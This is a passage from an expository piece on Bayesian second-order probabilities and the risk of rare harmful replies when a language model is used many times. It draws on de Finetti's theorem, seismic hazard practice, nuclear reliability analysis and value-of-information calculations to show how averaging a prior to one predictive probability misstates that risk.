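He tested this on a die that might be loaded in various ways. Each Pᵢ gives the long-run frequencies of the six faces under one kind of loading, while PP(i) is a degree of belief. Although these look like different kinds of probability, they can be multiplied, because both describe beliefs when someone bets on a single throw. A bet on the tenth throw is won or lost on that throw, not on the long-run frequencies, which matter only as a guide to what to believe about it.

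Kyburg's algebra is correct, but its consequences depend on what counts as an outcome. If w is the next reply, only the mean of p affects the sum. If w is a sequence of 1,000 replies, the same formula still gives the right decision, but averaging over i produces a distribution in which the replies are not independent. Kyburg's argument does not justify replacing that distribution with 1,000 independent draws at the mean rate. Kyburg warned that keeping only the separate distributions of i and w can lose information, because many joint distributions share them.

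Pearl reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his example, a coin from a dishonest gambler has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5, with a variance of 0.002. Pearl calculated that variance from the three possible conditions of the coin and their probabilities, without special notation for confidence. Low confidence in the 0.5 means that learning the coin's condition could change it. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) shows in modern mathematical terms that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model.

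### Averaging over p without losing information

The dispute becomes much smaller once one separates averaging from collapse. An evaluator who averages over p calculates the probability of every possible sequence of results. If a particular sequence of n draws contains k occurrences, its probability is

∫ p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) · f(p) dp

The unknown p has disappeared from the result, but its effects remain. Here are the probabilities for two draws with a uniform prior:

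| Result of two draws | Averaging over p | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Both show the behaviour | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Only the first shows it | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Only the second shows it | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Neither shows it | 1/3 | 1/4 |

In both columns, each draw taken alone has a one-half chance of showing the behaviour. But in the averaged column, an occurrence on the first draw raises the chance of one on the second to (1/3) / (1/2), or 2/3, which matches the Beta update. In the collapsed column, the chance stays at one half even after 100 occurrences in a row.

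Averaging loses nothing for repeated draws, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The theorem applies to an endless series of yes-or-no draws that a person regards as exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. For example, the person gives "yes, no" the same probability as "no, yes". De Finetti proved that exactly one second-order distribution gives all of that person's probabilities for sequences through the integral above.

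So an evaluator could state only beliefs about sequences of replies, without mentioning p, and still reason exactly like someone with a second-order distribution. Those beliefs also determine the distribution of p. The chance that one draw shows the behaviour is E[p], the chance that two both show it is E[p²], and so on, and only one distribution fits all these averages. Howard states that the probability of r occurrences in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n averages, so for a single trial it depends only on the mean.

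The theorem requires that the series could continue without end. Suppose an urn holds one black and one white ball, and someone draws both. "Black, white" and "white, black" each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. But no second-order distribution over a fixed p reproduces these probabilities, because every such distribution leaves some chance of drawing two balls of the same colour. The theorem covers repeated replies from a fixed model, since these could go on forever, but it does not strictly cover an evaluator who works through a short list of prompts without repeating any.

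De Finetti's theorem shows that second-order probabilities can be eliminated in principle. Hansson (2008), in *Do we need second-order probabilities?*, observes that people had often claimed this without offering a practical method, and introduces one for repeatable events that loses no information. For example, suppose that after 300 clean draws from a model, an evaluator is 95% sure that p is below 0.99%. The evaluator could restate this without p, using only replies that someone could count, by being 95% sure that under 0.99% of an extremely long run of replies will show the behaviour.

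Hansson nevertheless defends second-order probabilities, because a description without them is a less realistic account of how people think. The table above supports him. Few people would arrive at 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 directly, but those numbers follow easily from the assumption that the model has a fixed but unknown rate.

### Whether a probability can be unknown

De Finetti thought the idea of an unknown probability was meaningless. To him, a probability was a person's degree of belief, so there was no unknown quantity for a second-order distribution to describe. His theorem showed how to replace talk of an unknown p with beliefs about observable events.

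Pearl explains why assigning a probability to a probability is puzzling for ordinary events. Nobody can check whether an event's probability really was 0.3, because the event either happens or doesn't, after which its probability is 1 or 0. Reading probabilities as frequencies doesn't help much, because one would have to count how often a given frequency occurs. If a probability is instead someone's state of certainty, it is unclear what a state of certainty about that state would be.

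This objection has a good answer for a fixed language model. The weights, prompt and settings determine p, so a large enough calculation could settle a bet on whether p is above 1% without sampling a single response. *Second-order probabilities and belief functions* (Baron, 1987) treats an unknown probability like any other unknown quantity, such as the population of New York City. It also notes that "true probability" could mean several things, but here it clearly means p.

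An evaluator can have degrees of belief about p even though p follows mathematically from the weights. A strict follower of de Finetti could still object that a perfect reasoner with access to the weights would have no doubt about p, but no human evaluator is a perfect reasoner. Cheeseman similarly treats the probability that a given number is prime like any other degree of belief, although logic determines whether the number is prime.

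Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, raised a different objection in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Someone who needs a second-order distribution because they are unsure of a probability may also be unsure of that distribution, and would then need a third level, a fourth and so on without end. Kyburg reports that Savage accepted that people feel surer of some probabilities than others. Savage saw little use for this feeling except as a guide to which probabilities to revise when a person's beliefs conflict.

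The extra levels average out in the same way as the second. Suppose an evaluator gives equal weight to the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior. The average of the two is itself a prior over p, which removes the third level. If the evaluator then sees 300 clean draws, a result with a probability of 0.33% under the uniform prior and 3.26% under the Jeffreys prior, the weight on the Jeffreys prior rises from 50% to about 91%. The predictive probability that the next draw is not clean is 0.33% under the uniform prior and 0.17% under the Jeffreys prior, and the weighted average is 0.18%.

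An evaluator who was also unsure about the equal weights could average over possible weights too. For one draw, only the final mean would matter. This answer to Savage still requires weights at some level, so averaging does not help an evaluator who cannot defend any particular weights.

### Mean seismic hazard

For some decisions, earthquake engineers summarize their uncertainty with a single hazard curve, which shows the estimated number of times per year that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. Different assumptions about faults and ground motion give different curves, so the full result is a second-order distribution over annual rates. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argue that a decision that requires a single curve should always use the mean rather than the median or another percentile. They say the mean fits modern interpretations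 of probability and earlier practice in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose analysts give 40% weight to a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, 50% to 1 in 10,000 and 10% to 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.54 in 10,000, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the 1 in 1,000 rate, which has only 10% of the weight. The 1997 guidelines on seismic hazard describe the median as "sometimes the preferred central measure" because it is more stable, but the National Academies reviewers found no clear rationale in them for this practice.

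The reviewers also had a strong argument for the mean. Percentiles, unlike the mean, depend on the partly arbitrary division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of 100 requests to a language model, the median p is 0.1 if every request is equally likely to produce a harmful reply, but 0 if ten requests always produce one and the rest never do. The mean is 0.1 under both descriptions.

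But the mean is not always enough for seismic decisions. The National Academies reviewers cite work by Veneziano, who found that decisions should rest on the current mean alone if it will stay constant over the life of the project, but that possible changes also matter if new research may alter it. If the estimated hazard at a finished plant rises above a legal limit, the owner may have to pay for expensive strengthening, while an equal fall saves little. An owner who expects the estimate to change may therefore build a stronger plant than the current mean requires. A rule based only on the mean also gives owners little incentive to investigate a site, since on average they should expect no change in the mean.

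Marzocchi and Jordan (2017), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question what a mean hazard represents. They find both the strict subjectivist view that all probabilities are epistemic and the strict frequentist view that all are aleatory inadequate here. They define aleatory uncertainty through exchangeable sequences of observations, much as de Finetti's theorem treats repeated draws.

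*Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models* (Kwong and Jaiswal, 2023) describes a growing need for the US Geological Survey to publish percentile curves as well as mean hazard estimates. In most of the cases the paper examined, a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, reasonably approximated the epistemic uncertainty. The mean of such a distribution is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 1 the mean is 1.65 times the median, and with σ = 2 it is 7.4 times. Greater ignorance therefore raises the mean relative to the median, but a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell a well-known hazard from a poorly known one with a lower median.

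The National Academies reviewers suggested publishing each expert's mean estimate alongside the overall mean. A decision-maker could then see whether the choice depends on which expert is right, without relying on an arbitrary split between two kinds of uncertainty. Several teams testing the same language model could likewise publish each team's predictive probability alongside the overall mean.

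For a single building, the mean also passes the check on spread. In the three-rate example, the standard deviation is about 2.9 in 10,000 per year, which gives 0.014 when multiplied by a 50-year life. The chance that the shaking exceeds the chosen level at least once in those 50 years is 0.76% if the analyst keeps all three rates and 0.77% if the analyst uses only the mean. But a language model that has passed 300 clean draws could reach its 300th use within minutes of release, and by then the standard deviation multiplied by the number of uses is about 1.

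## When one predictive probability misstates the risk

Collapse treats future draws as independent at the mean rate, which can badly misstate the risk when a model runs many times. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it give a harmful reply to a certain prompt 10% of the time, and a 99% chance that it never gives one. The predictive probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Over 1,000 uses of the prompt, collapse gives a 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, chance of at least one harmful reply. But only a model with the flaw can give a harmful reply, and it would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 uses, so the evaluator's beliefs imply a chance of about 1%.

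The expected number of harmful replies is 1 under either calculation, but the likely outcomes differ. Under collapse, there is a 92% chance of 0, 1 or 2 harmful replies and about a 1 in 10 million chance of ten or more. The evaluator actually faces a 99% chance that the flaw is absent and no replies are harmful, and a 1% chance that the flaw exists and about 100 replies are harmful.

### Why uses of the same weights are correlated

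When the prompt and settings stay the same, every use of a model has the same p. Someone who knew p would learn nothing about the next reply from the last one. For an evaluator who doesn't know p, each result is evidence about p and therefore about all the other results.

To measure this dependence, let X₁ be 1 if the first draw shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and define X₂ the same way for the second draw. For a known p, the chance that both are 1 is p². Averaging over the second-order distribution gives E[p²], whereas collapse gives m², where m is the mean of p. The difference is the covariance of the two results:

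E[p²] − m² = Var(p)

Each result has a variance of m(1 − m), so the correlation between any two draws is

ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The denominator is the total variance of one outcome, and Var(p) is the epistemic part of it. So ρ is the share of the evaluator's uncertainty about one draw that comes from not knowing p. ρ is 0 for model A, 1 for model B and about 0.099 for the model that may have a flaw.

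This correlation exists only in the evaluator's beliefs. The replies are independent whatever the value of p, so searching the logs for harmful replies that follow one another too often would not reveal it.

Let K be the number of occurrences in N uses. Its variance is the sum of the N separate variances and the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(K) = N · m(1 − m) + N(N − 1) · Var(p) = N · m(1 − m) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

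Collapsing to one predictive probability leaves out the factor in square brackets. For 1,000 uses of the possibly flawed model, that factor multiplies the variance of the count by 100, so the standard deviation is 10 instead of 1.

Even a tiny correlation matters when there are many pairs. For the posterior from 300 clean draws and a uniform prior, ρ is 1/303, or about 0.003. Over 1,000 uses, this multiplies the variance of the number of failures by 4.3 and raises the standard deviation from 1.8 to 3.8.

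The error grows with the number of uses, N, because the shared part of the variance grows with the square of N. In a million uses, the expected number of occurrences is about 3,311. Collapsing the posterior to a single probability gives a standard deviation of 57 and a 95% range of roughly 3,200 to 3,420. The full posterior gives a standard deviation of about 3,300 and a 95% range from 84 to about 12,200.

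Engineers often use a model with two layers, an outer one for unknown parameters and an inner one for random outcomes. According to *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, they can replace the outer layer with its mean when its standard deviation is small enough relative to that mean. But a spread that is small enough for 1,000 uses may be too large for a million. In the earlier test with 1,000 occurrences in 300,000 draws, the standard deviation of p is only about 3% of its mean. Over a million uses, sampling randomness alone would give the count a standard deviation of 58, and ignorance about p alone would give 105. Together they give 120, so using only the mean of p would understate the spread by about half, even after a test this large.

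### The direction of the error

For a known p, the chance of no occurrence in N draws is (1 − p)^N. When N is 2 or more, the graph of this function is convex, which means that it bends upwards and never falls below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at p = m gives

(1 − p)^N ≥ (1 − m)^N − N(1 − m)^(N−1) · (p − m)

Now average both sides over the second-order distribution. The last term disappears because the average of p − m is zero, which leaves

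E[(1 − p)^N] ≥ (1 − m)^N

By Jensen's inequality, collapsing the evaluator's uncertainty about p into one predictive probability can only understate the chance of no occurrences, and so can only overstate the chance of at least one. The single probability gives the correct chances if N is 1 or the evaluator knows p exactly.

One occurrence is enough to end a clean record. Over 1,000 uses, a model with a p of 1% is almost certain to show the behaviour at least once. Raising p to 10% adds almost nothing to that probability, although it multiplies the expected count by ten. Putting probability on high values of p therefore raises the mean of p a lot but barely changes the chance of at least one occurrence.

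Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove this result for safety-critical systems whose service ends at the first failure, such as aircraft software. They also show that the average chance of a clean record cannot exceed 1 − m, because (1 − p)^N is never more than 1 − p. The chance of at least one occurrence therefore lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^N. With a mean of 1/302 and 1,000 uses, it ranges from 0.33% to 96.4%, depending on the distribution of p. The lowest value applies when p is either 0 or 1, as with model B.

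Collapse must also understate the chance of some larger count. The expected count can be written as a sum:

E[K] = P(K ≥ 1) + P(K ≥ 2) + … + P(K ≥ N)

Both calculations give a total of N · m, so if collapse makes the first term too large, it must make at least one of the others too small. Strigini and Wright make the same point about two systems with equal average failure rates. They also warn that the mean gives no general upper or lower bound on the probability of a particular number of failures, because the count at which the error changes direction depends on the whole distribution. Collapse never overstates the chance that every draw shows the behaviour. That chance is E[p^N], which is at least m^N because p^N is also convex.

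Widening a distribution to be cautious can lower the predicted risk. Beta(0.1, 30.1) has the same mean as the posterior from 300 clean draws, 1/302, but about three times the standard deviation. It lowers the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 uses from 77% to 30%. Strigini and Wright criticise a US nuclear handbook for describing a larger variance as conservative, and point out that an overconfident expert can be the safer one to rely on if the expert's mean is right. Their argument assumes that the mean stays the same. If an evaluator moves probability towards high values of p without balancing it lower down, the mean rises and the chance of an occurrence may rise too.

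The mean failure rate can even rank two systems in the wrong order. In an example from Strigini and Wright, one system has a failure rate known to be very close to 1 in 10,000, and it survives 1,000 demands with probability 0.905. Another has a mean failure rate of 1 in 100, but nearly all of that comes from a 1% chance that it always fails, so its probability of surviving 1,000 demands is close to 0.99. The second system is therefore almost ten times less likely to fail during those demands, although its mean is 100 times higher. It would still be the worse choice if both systems stayed in service after failing and every failure did equal harm, because its expected number of failures is 10, compared with 0.1 for the first system.

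The inequality also applies only when all the uses depend on a single unknown rate. Suppose an evaluator knows that one of two prompts has a p of 0.2 and the other a p of 0, but not which is which. Each prompt then has a mean of 0.1. If a task uses each prompt once, collapsing to the means gives a failure chance of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This slightly understates the correct figure, which is 20% because the task always includes the bad prompt.

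### A thousand uses after 300 clean draws

With a uniform prior and 300 clean draws, the chance of no occurrence in the next N uses is

∫ (1 − p)^N · 301(1 − p)^300 dp = 301 / (301 + N)

For 1,000 uses, the chance of no occurrences is 301/1,301, or 23%. The chance of k or more occurrences is the product of the first k fractions in the series 1,000/1,301, 999/1,300, 998/1,299 and so on. The collapsed calculation instead uses the binomial formula with p fixed at the single predictive probability, 1/302.

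| Occurrences in 1,000 uses | Full posterior | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| At least 1 | 76.9% | 96.4% |
| At least 3 | 45.4% | 64.3% |
| At least 4 | 34.9% | 42.2% |
| At least 5 | 26.8% | 23.9% |
| At least 10 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| At least 20 | 0.5% | about 4 in 10 billion |

Collapsing to one predictive probability overstates the chance of at least 1, 2, 3 or 4 occurrences and understates the chance of at least 5 or any higher number. For ten or more, the result is too low by a factor of about 32, so a team that can handle nine incidents would prepare for a 1-in-450 chance of being overwhelmed when the chance is 1 in 14.

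After 300 clean test draws, the formula puts the chance of at least one occurrence at 50% after 301 further uses, one more than the number of test draws. The next 300 uses therefore have roughly even odds of being clean as well. Collapsing to a single predictive probability would put the chance of an occurrence at 63% after 301 uses.

These figures still depend on the prior. The chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 uses is 77% under the uniform prior and 52% under the Jeffreys prior. Replacing the Jeffreys posterior with a single predictive probability raises the 52% to 81%. Using the full posterior avoids this error, but it doesn't determine which prior was reasonable.

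### Redrawing the rate or fixing it once

Cheeseman and Kyburg had played down the need for second-order probabilities in decisions. Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials*, replied with simulations of a program that interprets sentences by applying rules. Each rule it tries scores +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Each run has 100 tries, and the program cannot stop early. The success rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, so its mean is 0.5.

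Myers simulated 10,000 runs under each of two readings of that uncertainty. In one, the computer picked a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75 before every try. The scores formed the same single hump around zero as they did for a known success rate of 0.5. In the other, the computer picked a rate once and kept it for the whole run. The scores then formed two separate humps, around +50 and −50. The average was zero in both cases.

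If the rate is redrawn independently for each try, replacing it with its average gives the correct risk because the tries are independent. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates for two tries, the chance that both succeed is E[p₁ · p₂] = E[p₁] · E[p₂] = 0.25. If all tries in the run share one rate, that chance is E[p²] = 0.3125. The correlation between any two tries is then 0.25, which makes the variance of the score 25.75 times larger than with independent tries and raises its standard deviation from 10 to about 51.

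Myers pictures a cave full of urns. Redrawing the rate is like taking each ball from a new urn, whereas fixing it is like drawing every ball from the same one. He also describes a gambler choosing between two casinos for the afternoon. Casino A is fair. Casino B is known to cheat, but the gambler has forgotten whether it cheats for its customers or against them, and the casinos are too far apart to switch. A single bet would be equally attractive at either casino, but a whole afternoon at B will probably go either very well or very badly.

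Which casino is better depends on what the gambler needs. In Myers's simulation, the probability of scoring −20 or lower is 2.8% if the rate is known to be 0.5, and about 50% if the rate is fixed at either 0.25 or 0.75 and the gambler doesn't know which. The probabilities of scoring +20 or higher are the same. Someone who would be ruined at −20 should therefore prefer the known rate, and someone who can be rescued only by +20 should prefer the unknown one. Myers studies sudden drops of this kind, such as solar cells that melt when they overheat and stay damaged after the cooling returns. He concludes that people in a good position will tend to avoid uncertainty about a rate and people in a bad one will tend to seek it, but he calls this only a rule of thumb.

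A fixed language model that answers the same prompt many times is like the run with one rate, because its weights do not change between draws and so p stays the same. Myers rejects a constantly changing rate as a description of the everyday world, but something close to it happens when the prompts vary.

In the earlier test of five harmful requests, the estimated distribution of p across requests was Beta(1.6, 6.4), with a mean of 20%. Suppose this distribution is exactly right. If 1,000 users each send a different request from the same source, each reply has its own independently drawn p, and the number of compliant replies has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 13. If all 1,000 users send the same request from that source, the mean is still 200 but the standard deviation is about 134. In practice, the evaluator is also unsure of the 20% average, which has a standard error of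 about 7 percentage points after a test of five requests. That error is the same for all users, so even with 1,000 different requests it contributes a standard deviation of about 70 replies.

Myers notes that an action can involve repeated trials even when someone needs it to succeed only once. For example, a program might retry a prompt until a reply passes a check. At a success rate of 0.5, it needs 2 tries on average. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, the mean rate is still 0.5, but the program needs an average of 4 tries in the first case and 1.33 in the second, or 2.67 overall. A developer who estimates the number of tries from the mean success rate would therefore underestimate it.

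### What one failure reveals

An evaluator who starts with a uniform prior and sees 300 clean draws gives the next draw a 1/302 chance of showing the behaviour. If it does show it, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 301), and the chance for the following draw nearly doubles to 2/303, or 0.66%.

Nothing about the model has changed, only the evaluator's beliefs about p. In general, the new predictive probability is E[p²] / E[p], which can also be written as m + ρ(1 − m). The jump is therefore larger when the correlation is larger:

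| Evidence before the occurrence | Chance on the next draw | Chance after one occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 occurrences in 300,000 draws | 0.334% | 0.334% |
| None in 300 draws | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| 1% chance of a flaw with p = 0.1, otherwise p = 0 | 0.1% | 10% |

Howard observes that anyone who is not absolutely sure a coin is fair must raise their probability of heads after seeing a head. People usually treat coin tosses as unrelated, which is correct only if they know the coin's bias. In his nuclear power example, each plant in a group has a low probability of failure, but one failure significantly raises the probability of a second.

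The plants are closely analogous to a language model, but they are separate machines that may differ in ways nobody has noticed. Two uses of the same prompt and weights have exactly the same p, so evidence from one use applies fully to the other.

One failure also changes the forecast for a long period of use. Before the failure, the evaluator expected 3.3 failures in the next 1,000 uses and gave a 77% chance of at least one. Afterward, the evaluator expects 6.6 in the next 1,000 and gives a 95% chance of at least one more. An evaluator who had collapsed the posterior to a fixed rate of 1/302 would treat the failure as bad luck. Even after five failures in the first ten uses, that evaluator's rate would still be 0.33%, while the updated posterior would have a mean of 1.9%.

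Even 1.9% may seem low after five failures in ten uses. It is low because the calculation assumes that the 300 clean test draws came from the same output distribution as those ten uses. If that were true, five failures in ten would be extremely unlikely, so the evaluator should first check whether the prompt, the settings or the weights have changed since the test.

### Checking with the same model twice

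Developers sometimes run a model twice on the same task and rely on the second run to catch what the first one missed. Suppose that a model screens contracts for a forbidden clause, and that it found the clause in all 300 test contracts that contained it. Assume for now that the chance of missing the clause, p, is the same for every contract. With a uniform prior on p, the chance that one run misses the clause in a new contract is 1/302.

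Squaring that figure suggests that two runs will both miss the clause once in 91,204 contracts. But the two runs share the same unknown p, so the correct probability is

E[p²] = 2 / (302 × 303)

This is about 1 in 45,753, nearly twice the squared figure. The second run still reduces the risk greatly, but only by about half the factor that the simple calculation gives. The gap grows with more runs. The probability that five runs all miss the clause is about 116 times the fifth power of 1/302.

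Nuclear engineers call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains it with two valves, either of which can do the job alone. The system fails only if both fail to open. Engineers estimate both valves' failure probability from the same pooled records, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. The mean failure probability of a valve is 0.0015. Squaring that mean gives about 2.3 in a million, but the mean of the squared probability is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high.

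In a computer simulation, the remedy is to draw one failure probability on each pass and use it for both valves. For a language model, the program should draw p once for each simulated deployment and generate all the replies at that rate. Drawing a new p for every reply would reproduce Myers's changing rate and remove the correlation.

Drouin and colleagues also warn that ignoring the correlation can remove risks from an analysis altogether. A power plant can fail in so many ways that analysts usually discard combinations of failures whose estimated frequency is below some cut-off. If they multiply means as though the estimates were independent, they may discard a combination that belongs above the cut-off. Someone listing the ways several model-based safeguards could all fail could make the same mistake.

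The guidance separates this correlation from common-cause failures, where one event, such as a fire, disables several components. An analysis should include both. Two runs of a language model can also fail from a common cause. A misleading sentence in a contract may cause errors in every run that processes it, and a second run that is given the first run's verdict may repeat it.

Assuming that every contract has the same p usually overstates the benefit of a second run. If the model always misses the clause in 1 in 302 contracts, because of unusual wording, and always finds it in the others, the chance that both runs miss it is still 1 in 302. More testing would give a better estimate of how common such contracts are, but it would not make the second run more useful.

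Most cases probably fall in between. If the first run misses the clause, the chance that the second also misses it is again m + ρ(1 − m), provided Var(p) includes the differences between contracts as well as the evaluator's ignorance. For the distribution of the five harmful requests, ρ is 1/9, so two replies to a new request from the same source would both comply 5.8% of the time, whereas squaring the mean gives 4%. An evaluator can estimate the rate of double failures directly by running each test item twice and counting the items on which both runs fail.

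Using a different model for the second check can help, because it has its own p for each contract. If the two models' mean miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss the clause is m₁ · m₂ plus the covariance of their rates. The covariance is positive if the models tend to miss the clause in the same contracts. Collapsing each rate to its mean then understates the chance that the whole check fails, even on a single contract. For backup systems of this kind, Strigini and Wright find that an estimate based on the means is guaranteed to be pessimistic only when the system is less than about 60% reliable, which is too unreliable for most purposes.

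### Expected count and the chance of any occurrence

People can confuse the expected number of occurrences with the probability of at least one even when they know p exactly. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful output. They conclude that the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average, which is correct. But the footnote that contains this example also equates two different quantities:

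1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1

Here ε is one in a million and n is a million. The left side is the probability of at least one harmful output, and nε is the expected number. With these values, the probability is 63%, so 37% of days would have no harmful output. Some days would have two or more, which brings the average up to one.

The approximation works well only when nε is small, because the expected number of occurrences can rise without limit but the probability of at least one cannot exceed 100%. That probability is 0.995% when the expected number is 0.01, 9.5% when it is 0.1, and 95% when it is 3.

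The slip has little effect on Angell and colleagues' main point, that rare harmful outputs will occur when people use a model on a large scale. It matters more when p is uncertain. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that p is 0.001 for every query, and that otherwise p is zero. The mean of p is again one in a million and the expected number of harmful outputs is again one a day, but the chance of any harmful output on the first day is only 0.1%.

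The two cases differ even more over a year. If p is known to be one in a million for every query, the model will produce about 365 harmful outputs, spread over roughly 231 days. In the uncertain case, there is a 99.9% chance that it produces none all year and a 0.1% chance that it produces about 365,000, with around 1,000 of them on the first day.

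## Deciding whether to accept a model or test it further

After a round of tests, an evaluator can accept the model, reject it or make more draws. When losses add up over draws, the predictive probability is enough to choose between accepting and rejecting. Whether more draws are worthwhile also depends on how much the evaluator still has to learn about p, which the predictive probability doesn't measure.

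### Gambling machines with the same odds

Chapman's online essay *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* illustrates this with gambling machines. A player gets 100 one-dollar coins and can put as many as they like into a machine, which returns either two dollars or nothing for each coin. A brown machine pays out 45% of the time. Two green machines look identical, but one pays out 90% of the time and the other never does. The player knows all this and picks a machine at random from a sack.

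If the machine is brown, each coin returns 90 cents on average, so the player should keep all 100 coins. If it is green, the first coin has the same 45% chance of paying out, but the player should still play it because one payout would prove that the machine is the good one, and every later coin would then gain 80 cents on average.

The player also has to decide when to give up. Suppose the plan is to stop if the first s coins all lose, and otherwise to play all 100. On the good machine, the player always plays the first s coins and plays the rest unless all s lose, which has probability 0.1^s. On the bad machine, the player loses s coins. The expected final amount is

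100 + ½ · 0.8 · [s + (100 − s)(1 − 0.1^s)] − ½ · s

| Plan for a green machine | Expected final amount |
|---|---|
| Keep all the coins | $100.00 |
| Stop after 1 opening loss | $135.54 |
| Stop after 2 opening losses | $138.61 |
| Stop after 3 opening losses | $138.46 |
| Play all 100 whatever happens | $90.00 |

The best plan is to stop if the first two coins both lose. After one loss, the chance that the machine is the good one falls from 50% to 9%, but a second coin is still worth playing because a win would make it profitable to play 98 more. After two losses the chance is 1%, too low to justify a third coin. A player who knew from the start which green machine it was would expect to win $140, only about $1.40 more than a player who follows this plan.

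Chapman adds a blue machine whose payout rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the first coin again has a 45% chance of paying out. A win raises the chance for the next coin to 60%, and a loss lowers it to 33%. Neither result identifies the rate, so finding the best plan takes a longer calculation. An evaluator testing a language model is usually in this position.

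### Whether ordinary expected utility is enough

Chapman took the machines to show that a single probability cannot express everything the player knows, and offered a second-order distribution as one remedy. Several readers replied that ordinary expected utility already solves the problem, provided the player compares whole strategies, including what to do after each result. One of them, Jeremy Salwen, listed every strategy for a green machine and two coins. These are the average final amounts from his figures, with the same calculation for the brown machine:

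| Strategy | Brown | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both coins | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Play both | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Play the second only if the first pays out | $1.86 | $2.26 |
| Play the second only if the first loses | $1.85 | $1.44 |

The objection is correct, and Chapman agreed that standard decision theory gives the right answer. But Salwen's calculation uses the probability that both coins pay out, which is 0.405 for green and 0.2025 for brown, and nobody could work out both figures from 0.45 alone. One commenter accepted that some sets of probabilities are not enough to make a decision, but maintained that an adequate set always exists.

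By de Finetti's theorem, a player can use either probabilities for whole sequences of results or a second-order distribution. Another commenter pointed out that the distribution is more practical, because a player who keeps it up to date can forget the machine's colour and all the earlier results.

Salwen also gave an example where a second-order distribution would not help. An employee earns $100 a day, paid once a week, but never knows which day is payday. The employee gives each day a one-in-five chance of being payday, calculates that going to work brings in $20 on average, and stays at home every day. A second-order distribution concentrated at 0.2 would not change this calculation. The employee's mistake is to ignore the pay that today's work earns but that arrives on a later day.

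### The value of information

The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice available now, minus the expected loss if the decision-maker could see the information before choosing. Information is worth buying only if it costs less than this difference.

Suppose a company wants to use a model 1,000 times on one prompt. Each harmful reply would cost it £1,000, while having staff do the work instead would cost £2,000 in total. The evaluator started from a uniform prior and has sampled 300 replies, none of them harmful. The predictive probability that the next reply is harmful is therefore 1/302, and the expected loss from using the model is £3,311. On this evidence the company should use its staff. Using the model would be the better choice if its probability of a harmful reply, p, were known to be below 0.2%, where the two losses are equal.

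If the evaluator could learn p exactly, the company would use the model whenever p was below 0.2%. The expected loss would fall from £2,000 to £1,502, so perfect information is worth £498. No further test can be worth more than that for this decision.

Real tests give imperfect information. Suppose each extra draw costs 20p, including the time to check it. After m extra draws with k occurrences, the posterior mean is (1 + k) / (302 + m), and the company should use the model only if this mean is below 0.2%.

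| Extra draws | Results that would lead to using the model | Value of information | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | £0 | £20 | −£20 |
| 300 | No occurrences | £170 | £60 | £110 |
| 500 | No occurrences | £283 | £100 | £183 |
| 1,000 | At most 1 occurrence | £368 | £200 | £168 |
| 2,000 | At most 3 occurrences | £425 | £400 | £25 |

The chance of seeing no occurrences in 500 draws is 301/801, or 38%. The posterior mean would then be 1/802, which lowers the expected loss from £2,000 to £1,247. A 38% chance of saving £753 is worth £283. The evaluator can stop at the first occurrence, because the company would then use its staff anyway. Stopping there reduces the average number of draws to 295 and raises the net gain to about £224.

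Suppose instead that the company had seen 1,000 occurrences in 300,000 draws. The predictive probability is again about 0.33%, but the 0.2% threshold is more than 12 standard deviations away. More draws would almost certainly leave the choice unchanged, so the company should give the work to its staff immediately.

This decision also depends on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, 300 clean draws give a posterior mean of 0.17%, and the company should prefer the model to its staff even without another test. Evaluators should disclose when their recommendation depends on which of two standard priors they use.

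With many prompts, the same reasoning favours spending draws where they are most likely to change the decision.

### When describing the uncertainty has no value

Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) argue in *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has no value because it does not improve the decision, though official guidance often tells risk analysts to do it. In their view, uncertainty about the probability of a consequence is not worth describing when someone must take a final action on the information available now.

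To decide whether to test further, the evaluator finds the point at which the best action changes, then checks whether any result that could arrive before the decision is final would move the estimate past that point. In the example above, 100 more clean draws would lower the 95% upper bound on p from 0.99% to 0.74%, but they would lower the mean only to 0.25%, so the company would still use its staff.

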